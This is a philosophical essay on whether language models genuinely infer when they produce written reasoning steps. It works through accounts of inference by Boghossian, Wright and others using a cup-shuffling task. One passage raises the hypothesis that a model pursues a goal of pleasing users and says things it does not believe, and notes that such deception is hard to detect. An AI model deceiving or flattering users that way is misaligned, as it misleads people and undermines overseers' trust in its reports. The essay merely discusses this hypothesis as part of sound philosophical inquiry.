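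Wright leaves open one possible solution to this problem, which is that a state might guide a thinker in line with its content without the thinker having to process that content. But then some rational transitions require no taking, and he sees no reason why inferences shouldn't be among them.

Wright proposes instead that a thinker infers a conclusion when they accept the premises, move to accepting the conclusion, and do so for the reason that they accept the premises. He compares this with someone who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. The desire and the belief fully explain the trip. The person doesn't also need to think these are good reasons for going, and a smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Wright admits that he can't say what acting for a reason is, so much of the original question remains unanswered.

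McHugh and Way (2016) also reject the condition in *Against the Taking Condition*. The argument continues, and the programme of a June 2025 conference, posted by IUSS Pavia (2025), lists a talk by Boghossian called "Guidance By Rules" and a reply by Wright.

In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil suspects that everyone has chosen the wrong starting point. He starts instead with how odd it would be to say "Q; therefore, P. But that inference is a bad one." Someone who thought this would be seriously irrational, if it is possible to think it at all. The oddity is puzzling because drawing an inference doesn't seem to be a statement, so it isn't clear how it can conflict with one. Hlobil thinks the taking condition sounds right only because it suggests an explanation of this conflict. He argues that neither Boghossian nor Wright explains it, and says he knows of no account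 that does.

Even so, his observation gives us a reason to look for cases where a reasoner rejects a step and then uses it. If a person wrote 5 3 2 1 4, added that it didn't follow from the line before, and then applied the next shuffle to it, we would wonder whether they had drawn a conclusion at all, unless they were trying something out. We would wonder the same about a model that marks a line as mistaken and builds on it anyway, although Hlobil's test can't distinguish a model that reasons irrationally from one that doesn't reason.

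### What in the model could be the taking?

The easiest candidate to observe is a written statement. A model could write, "Moving the last cup to the front puts it first and shifts the others back one place, so the order is 5 3 2 1 4." Wright's dilemma applies to this sentence almost word for word. The first half is a general rule, and something still has to apply it to 3 2 1 4 5. A more specific statement, such as "3 2 1 4 5 becomes 5 3 2 1 4 when the last cup moves to the front", doesn't need to be applied, but a model that can write it has already worked out the answer in doing so.

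Stating the rule also seems to be separate from getting the cups right. The small models that He and colleagues trained wrote only the running result after each instruction, without "so" or any explanation, and got every test list right. A larger model can write "therefore" between any two lines, whether or not the later one depends on the earlier.

In the tests on larger models, the prompt supplied the rule as a table showing where each rotation leads from every position. A model that reads the next position off this table resembles a person Wright describes in a footnote, who takes someone else's word that certain premises support a conclusion and accepts the conclusion on that basis. Wright asks whether that person has inferred anything, but doesn't answer.

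Another candidate is a state inside the forward pass. Between reading the shuffle and writing the new order, the model's activations might represent where each cup goes, but that would only be part of working out the answer. Taking requires a state that represents the old order and the shuffle as supporting the new order, and that leads the model to write it. The proofs don't require such a state. In the constructions that show how a transformer can use its written steps, the layers look up earlier values and combine them, and nothing represents the result as justified.

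Researchers could still look in trained models for a state of taking the premises as support. They might find an internal signal that is strong when a line follows from the one before and weak when it doesn't, then check whether changing the signal changes what the model writes. This finding wouldn't satisfy Boghossian if the signal belonged only to a part of the thinker. Researchers would also have to answer Wright's question of how the signal arises for an order the model has never seen.

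Taking the premises as support might instead be a disposition that shows up across many cases. The 120 orders and 120 shuffles give 14,400 possible moves, and a model could get all of them right. Boghossian's objection that dispositions are finite and rules are not has less force here, because the rule for one move covers only a finite number of cases.

The same complaint applies when the lists get longer. Huang and colleagues' cup models, trained on short lists, went wrong on much longer ones. They may have been following the right rule and making mistakes, or following another rule that agrees with it only on short lists. Boghossian mentions a similar puzzle about people, which the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein: what makes it true that someone follows the ordinary rule and not one that differs only in cases too large for them to work out? With a model, we can at least inspect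 the mechanism. Huang and colleagues found that attention to the correct shuffle weakened on longer lists, which looks more like a mistake in following the rule than like a different rule. But the mechanism explains the disposition causally, and Boghossian wanted an explanation that also shows why the move is reasonable from the thinker's point of view.

If asked why it wrote 5 3 2 1 4, the model would probably cite the previous line and the shuffle. Boghossian considers a similar proposal for people, on which the premises are a thinker's reasons if the thinker would offer them when asked. He rejects it because having a reason involves causation, and what someone would say later can't settle what caused an earlier belief. A person's answer may still be good evidence of the cause, but a model's answer is weaker evidence, because the model produces it in new passes and can easily write a sensible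 reply from the text alone.

Valaris's version fits a model more easily, since it doesn't require a taking state that comes before the conclusion. If each digit is one token, the model's choice narrows as it writes the line. Of the 120 possible orders, 24 remain after it writes 5, 6 after the 3, and 2 after the 2, until only 5 3 2 1 4 is left. But any program that predicts text narrows its choices this way, even when completing a nursery rhyme, so narrowing isn't enough for believing the conclusion in Valaris's sense. For that, the model would have to exclude ways the cups might stand, not just strings of digits, and commit itself to a view of where they are, so that we could hold it to what it wrote.

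### The pass between two written steps

Each of these versions faces a difficulty because of how transformers work. Later forward passes can read a written step, but the model gets from that step to the next through a forward pass, which isn't part of the text.

A list of a thousand shuffles, with five digits per line, takes at least 5,000 such passes. If ten more tokens were enough to justify each digit in writing, the chain would grow by 50,000 tokens, and another unwritten pass would produce each of those. Writing more makes the written steps smaller, but it also adds more unwritten ones. A rule in the prompt could cover every line at once, but each pass would still have to apply it. The first token of the chain has no written step before it.

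A model's chain of thought can be reasoning even if whatever moves it from one line to the next is always outside the text. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles," Achilles' notebook is a chain of thought that keeps getting longer without the Tortoise drawing the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts every line except the conclusion, so what he lacks can't be another premise. He fails to do something with the premises he already has.

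A person working on paper also relies on steps that aren't written down. If she tracks the cups by writing 3 2 1 4 5 and then 5 3 2 1 4, nothing on the paper produces the second line. Even if she also writes down the rule, something unwritten has to take her from the rule to the new order. If she goes through the rule in her head, something other than those thoughts has to take her to the new order. Wright concludes that all thinking must, at some level, include moves that the thinker makes without a further thought to approve them. Boghossian's basic notion of rule-following allows for an unanalysed move at the same point. An unwritten pass produces every token the model writes, but this isn't a defect peculiar to the model, because any reasoner has to make some moves without a licence.

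Still, this answers only one objection. The ten-line program for tracking the cups also moves from one stored order to the next without a stated justification, and the regress doesn't show that the program reasons. The unwritten move must also be of the right kind. For Boghossian, it must be the thinker's own act of following a rule, and a conclusion that merely appears after a run through the premises is mental jogging. That description closely fits a model that writes a line, runs a pass and then has the next line added to its text. For Wright, the model must accept the new order because it accepts the old one, where "because" gives a reason. Adding more written steps could not meet either requirement.

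A defender of the model might point out that it can check itself. It can write that the last cup was number 5, that 5 now comes first, and that the other four are still in the same order. This resembles the conscious review that Boghossian expects of a rational person. The model's review consists of more written lines with more unwritten passes between them, but a person's review must also eventually rest on moves that she doesn't review. The remaining difference is that Boghossian thinks a person is aware, or can become aware, of why she goes from one belief to the next. A longer chain wouldn't settle whether anything in a model amounts to that awareness.

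Serial problems give some indication of how large the unwritten moves can be. If the conjecture is right, no model can work out the final order in a single pass for lists of every length. The chain breaks the task into moves small enough for a pass to make. Similarly, an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms in one move. How far a single move can reach varies in both cases. In He and colleagues' work, models with more layers got much further into a list without writing anything, as a Ramanujan might get further from the axioms than an ordinary person. The parallel is only partial, because Boghossian's point is that a person can't see so distant a conclusion as supported, while the limit on a pass concerns what it can compute, whether or not the model sees anything as supported.

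### Who would be doing the inferring

A person-level inference also needs a subject, and it is disputed what that subject would be for a language model. It might be the trained network, one run of the network on a single text, or the character in whose voice the model writes.

Whether the thinker is the network or a single run affects what could count as taking the premises as support. The same network can work on thousands of lists at once, so if it is the thinker, it seems to believe that the cups stand at 5 3 2 1 4 in one conversation and at 2 1 5 3 4 in another. A single run has one list and one current order, so it is easier to credit with a conclusion. But each forward pass is then only a part of the thinker. A state inside a pass that registers support would be like a state of someone's visual system, and we would need a reason to treat it as the thinker's own view of the evidence.

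## Accounts on which a rule-governed transition is enough

If every inference required the thinker to have a view of how the evidence supports the conclusion, people would infer much less than we usually suppose. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that people can infer quickly, involuntarily and without being aware of it. In their example, you are absorbed in a book and don't consciously notice the door of your flat open and shut. Your roommate is rarely home and the landlord comes in more often, but you know that the landlord is abroad. You look up from the book believing that your roommate is home. Mere association would have brought the landlord to mind, since you have heard him at the door more often.

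### Bare and rich transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic form of inference a *bare inferential transition*. A move from one thought to another counts as one if it meets three conditions:

- Both thoughts are *discursive*, which means that they have definite parts, as a sentence has words. A picture isn't discursive, because you can cut it anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene.
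- The mind has a built-in rule that leads from thoughts with the structure of the first to thoughts with the structure of the second.
- Nothing else is responsible for the move.

In their sense, a mind has a built-in rule if a thought that fits the first half of the rule produces a thought that fits the second half, unless something interferes. The standard example is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". A mind with this rule makes the familiar inference about rain and wet streets, and it would make inferences of the same form about any other subject. The mind doesn't have to represent the rule, so the Tortoise's regress doesn't start.

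They regard this as an implicit form of taking the premises as support, because the rule helps to produce the conclusion. A *rich inferential transition* is one that the thinker is also disposed to endorse by thinking "p, therefore q". Neither form has to be conscious. If a logician has persuaded herself that modus ponens is invalid, her mind still moves from the premises to the conclusion, but she wouldn't endorse the move, so her transition is only a bare one.

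The built-in rule also has to be a logical one. Someone could design a system with a rule that takes it straight from "it's raining" to "the streets are wet", but that rule concerns rain and not the structure of thoughts, so the move wouldn't be an inference. A person who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is inferring only if she also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that otherwise she has merely come to associate the two.

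### Telling an inference from an association

Inferences respond to evidence in a way that associations don't. If you learned that bananas are red and that you had been the victim of a prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana, but you would still associate bananas with yellow. To weaken that association, you would have to repeatedly encounter bananas without yellow and yellow without bananas, a process psychologists call extinction. If no amount of this conditioning can change a link, the link isn't an association.

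Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support the distinction with experiments. People who go through a harsh initiation tend to like the group more afterwards, although association should make them like it less. The proposed explanation is that the new member reasons unconsciously. He believes that he isn't stupid and that only a stupid person would suffer so much for a poor group, so he concludes that the group is excellent. The effect disappears in people with lowered self-esteem, as it should if they don't believe that they aren't stupid.

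In another experiment, people read a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds. The researchers then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be seen consciously, and this made q come to mind more easily. Flashing q didn't do the same for p. Associations in principle work in both directions, so the difference suggests that people were following the logic of the sentence.

### Children, birds and chimpanzees

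Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, arranges the things people call inference on a scale. Fully explicit reasoning is at the top, followed by quick adult inferences such as the one about wet streets, then inference in children, and finally animals, the visual system and machines. He counts the first three as inference, so he has to explain how automatic inferences can involve taking the premises to support the conclusion.

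He answers that the taking is tacit. Someone who has had a phone for months unlocks it with her mind on other things, but she still knows the steps and will go through them if something goes wrong. He points out that children start saying "so" early. He guesses that they grasp the idea of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality, though he admits he doesn't know the research.

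Boghossian counts children as inferring, but not animals or machines, because he ties inference to responsibility. We tell a child not to jump to conclusions, but if a machine reasons badly, we blame at most its designers, builders or users. He also doubts that an animal could have done otherwise. He openly stipulates that this is the notion of inference that matters for judging people's rationality. He allows that transitions that depend on what a state represents may be all that people mean when they say that animals and machines infer. A model could therefore make such transitions without inferring in his sense.

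The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks some animals reason. A nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops for a particular animal that has proved harmless. A frog, by contrast, will snap at one metal pellet after another as if they were flies.

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, looks for a form of taking that such animals could manage. He starts with Sam, a football fan who concludes that Real Madrid lost because Barcelona won. The teams did play each other that day, but Sam hates Real Madrid and would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any premise. A genuine reasoner would draw the conclusion only if the premises reasonably supported it, and would give it up on learning that a premise was false.

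Melis suggests that, from the reasoner's own point of view, taking the premises as support may be a feeling that the step is right. Such feelings can guide behaviour without any thought about evidence. In one type of experiment, animals learn to sort dense patterns from sparse ones and are penalised for mistakes. When they can skip a trial, they do so mainly in borderline cases. Melis thinks the feeling avoids the regress because it doesn't involve accepting any further claim.

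Melis also discusses a 2023 study by Engelmann and colleagues, in which chimpanzees knew that food was in one of two cups and then saw that one cup was empty. They chose the other cup 95% of the time. They may have reasoned by elimination, or they may have simply searched the only place left, without concluding that the food must be there. In a harder test, one piece of food was in cup A and another was in either B or C. The chimpanzees chose A, the only certain option, just 51% of the time. Engelmann and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees use logic even with two cups. Melis replies that the harder test requires comparing probabilities, so failing it shows little about the easier one. Similarly, when a language model does well on short problems and badly on harder ones, its failures may show little about how it solves the short ones.

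### Bare transitions in the cup problem

In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, a rule can be built into a model's architecture even if the model learned it during training. Whether it is built in depends on how the model would go from one state to the next if nothing interfered. Computer scientists, by contrast, use "architecture" for the layout of a network's layers.

One example is a small model that is given the cup order 3 2 1 4 5 and "the last cup moves to the front", and produces 5 3 2 1 4. The rule applies regardless of which cup is which, so it is partly about structure. But it also depends on the meanings of "last" and "front", which aren't logical words. If the model has learned only to produce the new order, its step is like that of the system that goes straight from rain to wet streets. The step follows a rule and is not an association, but strictly speaking it isn't an inference.

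The case for inference is stronger when the model has the rule in its text. In He and colleagues' version of the problem in words, each entry in the table of rotations amounts to a conditional: if the object is in this orientation and turns this way, it ends up in that one. A model that applies the entry because it has a general ability to use conditionals makes a bare inferential transition. So does a model that writes out how the cups move and then applies what it wrote. Something unwritten still has to apply the written rule, but on this account a built-in logical rule can do that.

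The private code of bird names is a weaker case of inference. The word "heron" has no parts that stand for the places of the cups, so a model can't use the word's structure to get from "heron" to "wren". It would need a separate conditional for each of the 14,400 possible moves. Without those conditionals, no step would be an inference, even if the model needed every name in the chain.

The account may seem too strict, since working out where a cup goes looks like inferring even if one doesn't state the rule. One could relax it by accepting any rule that works on the structure of a thought. The digits would then qualify, but so would the ten-line program, unless its stored list of cups isn't a thought.

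The contrast between evidence and conditioning suggests a test for larger models. Halfway through a list, a prompt could redefine "move the last cup to the front" to mean moving it to second place. If the model's next line follows the new meaning, the model is responding to a premise. If it keeps writing the old result until further training changes its weights, it is acting more like someone with an association. Showing only that training can change the step would not distinguish the two cases, because enough training can change almost anything a network does.

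### A rule or a stock of patterns

A model could get every move right by storing all 14,400 of them. Researchers can check whether it has learned something more general by testing it on moves left out of training.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a test of this sort with the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They excluded from training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the model did equally well on those games. This rules out simple memorisation, but later researchers suggested that the model chose its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Success on new cases therefore doesn't establish that a model follows one general rule.

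Training scores are even less informative. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition. It soon memorised the training examples and got them all right, but it failed on new ones. Much later in training, it learned a general method, which places the numbers around a circle and adds them there, and then discarded the memorised answers.

Another measure is accuracy on lists longer than any in training. Huang and colleagues' cup models did badly on these until they had further training. Scores for whole lists can mislead, because a model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will finish only about 37% of thousand-shuffle lists without a mistake. It would be more useful to measure how often a line is right when the line before it was right, and whether this rate falls as the list goes on. A steady rate would suggest that the model follows a rule and occasionally makes a mistake.

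Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for such slips. A mind can have a rule built in and still break it often, if the errors come from another system or from something below the level of thought, such as a limit on memory. In Huang and colleagues' models, attention to the correct shuffle was weaker on longer lists, which might count as such a limit. Researchers could check by forcing the model's attention onto the correct shuffle and seeing whether it then writes the correct step. Without such checks, a defender could excuse any failure as a slip.

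Researchers can also change the subject matter, for example by giving the cups new names, since a rule about structure should still apply. But people don't fully meet this standard. Melis cites a well-known experiment in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a conditional. Most get it wrong when the conditional is about vowels and even numbers, and most get it right when it is about stamps on sealed letters. So a model that does worse with unfamiliar names may still be inferring, since people plainly infer and their performance also depends on the subject matter.

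### Whether a model's states have content

The account of bare transitions assumes that the states at each end are thoughts, with meaning as well as structure. Without that assumption, a simple program that applies modus ponens to strings of symbols would count as inferring.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have states that represent the world. They look for these states in the model's activations, the temporary patterns of numbers inside the network, and not in the text it writes. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so they take five conditions from different theories and argue that language models meet each one:

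- **The states carry information.** Using only the Othello model's activations, a separate classifier could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.
- **They affect what the model does.** When researchers altered the activations for a square, the model predicted different moves.
- **They take part in recognisable reasoning.** Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, combined separately stored facts to answer a question.
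- **Their relations mirror relations in the world.** After seeing examples of only northerly or easterly directions on a grid, GPT-3 could correctly name southerly and westerly ones.
- **They result from selection.** Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help an organism survive.

A common objection is that a model trained on text has never seen a cup. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing something doesn't require direct contact with it. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A person solving the cup problem doesn't deal with any real cups either.

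It is harder to say what the states represent. The same 60 results can describe arrangements of five cups or orientations of one object, as they did in He and colleagues' two versions of A5. If a small model has seen only digits, nothing seems to make its states about cups in particular. A large model has at least learned a lot about cups from text. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that similar structure can't determine what a state refers to, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. They also leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which require stable dispositions to act.

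In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then argue that mental capacities are connected, so that whatever reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions require intentions and goals, and that anything that selects answers to address questions can reason. If this is right, a model that tracks the cups and answers our questions about them can reason, whether or not it writes any steps.

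The weak point is the starting observation, because the sceptic doubts that ChatGPT really understands. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) maintains that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions, which makes the observation less secure. Cappelen and Dever's best reply is that we learn about other people's minds in the same way, without examining their neurons. They add that a model could be a text predictor and also something more, just as a van Gogh is both pigment in oil and a work of art. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses models because of how they work, but it gives a sceptic little reason to accept the observation.

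Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who compare language models to role-players, are more cautious. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Shanahan and his colleagues worry that a slight change in the prompt can make a model behave very differently. Beliefs and desires should explain how someone pursues the same goals in many situations, and such goals are hard to find in a model whose behaviour depends so much on wording. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to their position and suggest two replies.

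One possibility is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. That would be difficult to confirm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can work out an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both what it wants and what it believes.

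The other reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. This fits the cup problem better because each run has only one list. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives some support for describing models this way, arguing that an account of their low-level algorithms alone would miss much of what they can do.

The comparison with role-play also has a limit. An actor can play a grieving widow without feeling grief, but an actor who keeps giving the right order of the cups after a thousand random shuffles must be tracking them, or getting help from someone who is. A model that keeps giving the right order isn't only pretending to do the work, though this leaves open whether the work involves any thoughts.

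### Thoughts, notes and mere text

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are programs built around a language model, think in English. If the same is true of a model's chain of thought, a written line such as "5 3 2 1 4" is itself a thought, and the move to the next line is a transition between thoughts. The line also has definite parts, as a bare transition requires.

If the content is in the activations, as Goldstein and Levinstein propose, a line of written reasoning is more like a note that a thinker writes and then reads. For Cappelen and Dever, the line could be an assertion that expresses what the model believes. In both cases a thinker uses the line as a symbol, and any inference takes place in the thinker, which reads one line and writes the next.

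If the model has no thoughts, the line still stores information that the model needs, and it may mean something to us. But it is neither a thought nor a note written by a thinker, and the model doesn't infer anything from it.

Written steps meet the condition that thoughts have definite parts more easily than a network's activations do. Researchers disagree about whether activations have parts that combine as words do. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a model can handle "A is B" and still fail with "B is A", but they also cite work suggesting that networks can combine parts systematically. Interventions like those on the Othello model could help settle this for the cups. If researchers could change the state for the cup in one position and leave the other four as they were, only that cup should change in the model's next line, wherever the shuffle had moved it.

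## Whether being computationally necessary matters to being an inference

Philosophers' accounts of inference don't mention how hard a problem is to compute. Neither Boghossian nor Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask whether the thinker could have reached the same conclusion without the premises. So it isn't obvious why proving that a model needs its written steps should support the claim that it infers.

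### A carry register

Take an old adding machine that works through two numbers one column at a time, from the right. It prints a digit for each column and keeps the carry, 0 or 1, in a small register. To add 478 and 356, it does the following:

- 8 + 6 = 14, so it prints 4 and sets the register to 1.
- 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so it prints 3 and leaves the register at 1.
- 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so it prints 8.

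The correct answer is 834, but if someone jams the register at 0, the machine prints 724. Jamming the register is like erasing a model's chain, because the register's contents no longer depend on the sum. For two numbers of ten random digits each, accuracy falls from 100% to about 1 in 400, since the machine is right only when no column produces a carry.

The machine's need for the register is also a matter of principle, because it prints each digit before it reads the next column. After the ones column, the remaining columns of 478 + 356 and 471 + 356 are identical, but the next digit must be 3 in the first sum and 2 in the second. Something inside the machine must therefore differ between the two sums, and whatever differs serves as the register. Unlike the proof about transformers and cups, this proof does not depend on a conjecture.

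Addition may seem a poor test, because a differently built circuit can work out all the carries in parallel. But a drum could also solve the cup problem, with 120 positions, one for each order of the cups, by turning to a new position as it reads each shuffle. Any machine that reads the list of shuffles once needs at least 120 internal states, because with fewer, two different orders would have to share a state and the machine would give the same answer for both. For this problem, the drum needs its positions at least as surely as a transformer needs its chain.

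Few people would say that the drum infers the order of the cups. Some might, since, as Boghossian notes, people commonly speak of computers and calculators as making inferences. Anyone who uses the word that way can apply it to language models too, but the theorems about transformers then give no further reason to do so, because in that sense an adding machine infers even when the sum is easy.

A thinker can also need a step without inferring anything from it, even if the machines fail to infer only because they have no thoughts. Many people can't recall the fourth line of a song unless they sing the first three. They understand every line and need each one to get to the next, but they don't infer the fourth from the third.

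### Easy inferences

If an inference had to be computationally necessary, the usual examples would not qualify. The rain inference, for example, takes a single AND gate. He and colleagues discuss Jev, a model released in September 2026 that gives probabilities for all the possible answers after one forward pass. It is meant for jobs such as classifying messages, and it writes no steps. Requiring necessity would correctly imply that Jev never infers from written steps, but it would also imply that Jev couldn't infer in any other way, whatever happened inside that pass.

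A person who writes out an easy proof can infer every line of it. Suppose she proves that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. She writes the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2a + 2b + 2, rewrites this as 2(a + b + 1), and concludes that the sum is even. She has known this since school and could have said so at once. Boghossian treats working out a proof as fully explicit reasoning, his paradigm of inference. He also allows that an inference may change only the basis for a belief. She used to believe the result because a teacher told her, and now she believes it because of the proof.

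Wright points out that people also infer from suppositions, and even from claims they think are false, for example to see whether something absurd follows. They may already be certain that the claim is false, and so not need any of the steps to know it.

Another difficulty is that whether a model needs a chain depends on its size. Without a chain, He and colleagues' eight-layer models got much further into a list than their two-layer models. A model of each size could write out the running result for a list that only the larger can manage in a single pass, getting each new line from the one before. Only the smaller model would need to write anything, but both would do the same thing with every line, so it would be strange if only the smaller one were inferring.

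An inference requires the thinker to use the premises. Whether the thinker needed them is a separate question, which depends on what else it could have done.

### From needing a step to using it

Necessity is still good evidence of use. If a model solves a problem that it can't solve without its steps, it must have used them. It can't have decided on the answer first and written the steps afterwards.

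The content of the steps then helps explain the answer. Suppose a model answers 5 4 2 1 3 after a final shuffle that swaps the second and fifth cups. It gives this answer rather than 5 1 2 4 3 because the previous line was 5 3 2 1 4 rather than 5 3 2 4 1. A row of dots couldn't explain this, because it would have been the same however the cups were shuffled.

In everyday cases, nobody can prove that a person's stated reasons are the ones that led to their belief. Sam, the football fan whose hatred of Real Madrid makes him believe the team lost, may sincerely cite Barcelona's win as his reason. But if the conjecture holds, we can prove that when a model gets long lists of shuffles right, its answer depends on the chain as a whole.

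How far this goes towards inference depends on what else inference involves. Boghossian lists three features of the notion that matters for judging someone's rationality. He calls them basing, quality and responsibility:

- **Basing** means that the thinker establishes the premises as their reason for believing the conclusion. Necessity supports part of this, because it shows that the conclusion depends on the premises. But a cause can operate without being anyone's reason, as the drum's positions do.
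- **Quality** means that we can assess the belief as resting on good or bad reasons. A wrong line in a chain is certainly an error, but so is a wrong digit from a worn adding machine. To call it a bad reason, we would already have to know that it was a reason.
- **Responsibility** means that others can hold the thinker to account for reasoning well or badly. Boghossian remarks that people may digest their food well or badly but aren't responsible for it, except indirectly, because they don't control it.

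Responsibility also requires that the thinker could have done otherwise, which is compatible with a step being necessary. A model that can't succeed without a step can still leave it out or get it wrong. Likewise, a mathematician who knows only one route to a theorem is responsible for how carefully she follows it. The proofs have no bearing on whether a model has the right kind of control.

Necessity matters a little more on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, which requires that a built-in logical rule alone be responsible for the move. If the chain is necessary, we can rule out that the model reached the answer in a single pass without using the chain. But the model might still produce each line through a stored association between a particular order, a particular shuffle and the result, and it would need the chain just as much. The theorems limit how much work fits into each round,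 and they apply equally whether that work is rule-following or association.

### Where in the chain the inferring would happen

Premise 4 of the argument is about drawing an answer from the content of earlier steps. But when the last line of the chain reads 5 4 2 1 3, the model only has to copy it, which takes a single pass. A person who copies the bottom line of a sum into the answer box has already finished inferring. If the model infers anything about the cups, it does so when it produces one line of the chain from the line before.

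This weakens the link between the mathematics and the philosophy. The sequence of lines has serial depth, but each transition has little, since a circuit can look up the new order in a table. The proofs show that the model needs a great many such moves in a row, whereas the philosophical accounts concern the individual move, which is about as easy as the rain inference. Similarly, a theorem can be hard to reach because its proof is long, even when every line is easy.

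A defender can accept this and restate premise 4 as "if each transition in the chain is an inference, the model has inferred the answer." Necessity then guarantees that the answer depends on the transitions, and not on some other computation that they merely accompany, but it can't make the transitions inferences if they aren't already.

Not every transition in an ordinary chain is a candidate for inference. Large models restate the question, announce what they are about to do and repeat earlier results. He et al. suggest that developers remove some of this by prompting a model to write as few steps as possible, or by training it to stop after its first correct answer. Developers can repeat this until only the steps that rely on earlier steps remain. On inputs where they shorten the chain further, accuracy falls to the ceiling.

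Searching for the shortest text that still gives the right answer might help to find the lines a model cannot do without, but it would miss many inferences. It would cut the proof about odd numbers down to its conclusion, although the person who wrote the proof inferred every line.

### Calculation and argument

There is a serious objection to treating these problems as the best cases of inference in language models. The more a task resembles what people ordinarily call reasoning, the weaker the evidence that a model needs written steps to do it. Researchers can prove that the steps are necessary, usually by assuming an unproven conjecture, for following shuffles and working out the output of a circuit, but these tasks look like mechanical calculation. Nobody knows how well models could do competition mathematics without written steps, and nobody has proved anything comparable about legal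 argument or about working out who came into the flat.

This is partly because proving a limit on what a single pass can do requires an exact definition of the right answer for inputs of every length. Tasks with such a definition tend to be mechanical, and nobody has one for a good argument about capital punishment.

One reply is that people also infer when they calculate. The essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* uses addition as an example of reasoning. Someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not just 23 + 37, and can quickly learn to add in other number bases once they know about them. In base 8, 23 + 37 is 62, because 3 + 7 makes one eight with two left over. A person who understands carrying can work this out after a short explanation, while a decimal adding machine will still print 60.

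The essay describes a similar test of GPT-4. The model was very accurate at working out what short Python programs print, but much less accurate when told to number the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 is an old model, so the test design is more useful than the result. For the cups, one could number the places from right to left and see whether a model still applied the shuffles correctly.

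However, not all human calculation is inference. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 6 is 42 recalls it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that a transition can begin as an inference, become an association through repetition, and still feel like an inference. On their view, a person multiplying on paper probably recalls the single-digit products and infers when she applies a general rule about what to carry.

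Boghossian would be less troubled by fluency. His example is a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides each stroke without the player inferring anything from it. An intention to carry the tens could guide someone practised at arithmetic in the same way. On his account, she infers because she is trying to find something out and controls how she does it.

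So we can't deny that someone is inferring just because the task is mechanical. This only partly answers the objection, because the adding machine calculates too. If a person infers when she adds and the machine doesn't, something besides the calculation must make the difference, and we would have to find it in the model too.

Another reply is that the proofs also cover a task that is plainly deduction. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a jumbled list of others, such as "it rained last night" and "if it rained last night and the drains are blocked, the road is flooded". One can translate any circuit into such a list. If gate 4 is an AND gate that reads gates 2 and 3, it becomes "if gate 2 is on and gate 3 is on, gate 4 is on", plus conditionals for the cases in which gate 4 is off. This kind of deduction is therefore at least as hard as the circuit value problem, so if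 TC0 differs from P, no single pass can do it correctly for lists of every length. With a chain, a model can write down each statement that follows and then look for the next conditional it can apply.

Each step here is a rain inference with an extra condition, and it uses the logical rule that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take as their standard example. The objection is therefore too broad, since the same kind of proof applies to at least one task made up entirely of textbook inferences. But a model must write the steps down only when the list is long and awkward, and most arguments in conversation have only a few steps. Arguing also involves deciding which premises to accept and which questions to ask, and no theorem shows that a model needs written steps for that. A short program could also make these deductions, so being necessary isn't enough to make the steps inferences, just as it wasn't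 for the adding machine.

### Pencil and paper

A person multiplying on paper seems the closest human parallel to a model with a chain. In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) compare working out 347 × 957 in one's head with doing it on paper. On paper, the person uses her eyesight to keep the columns in line, writes down what to carry instead of remembering it, and can see how far she has got. Adams and Aizawa defend the view, which they take to be common sense, that the thinking goes on in the brain and the paper is a tool.

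Andy Clark and David Chalmers hold that thinking can extend into the tools people use. In their best-known example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address in it is one of his beliefs. Their principle is that a process that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head also counts when it happens outside the head.

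Adams and Aizawa, in *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, quote Alva Noë, who notes that many calculations require pencil and paper and asks why these shouldn't then count as part of the "necessary substrate" of calculating. This is close to concluding that a written step is part of an inference because the model needs it.

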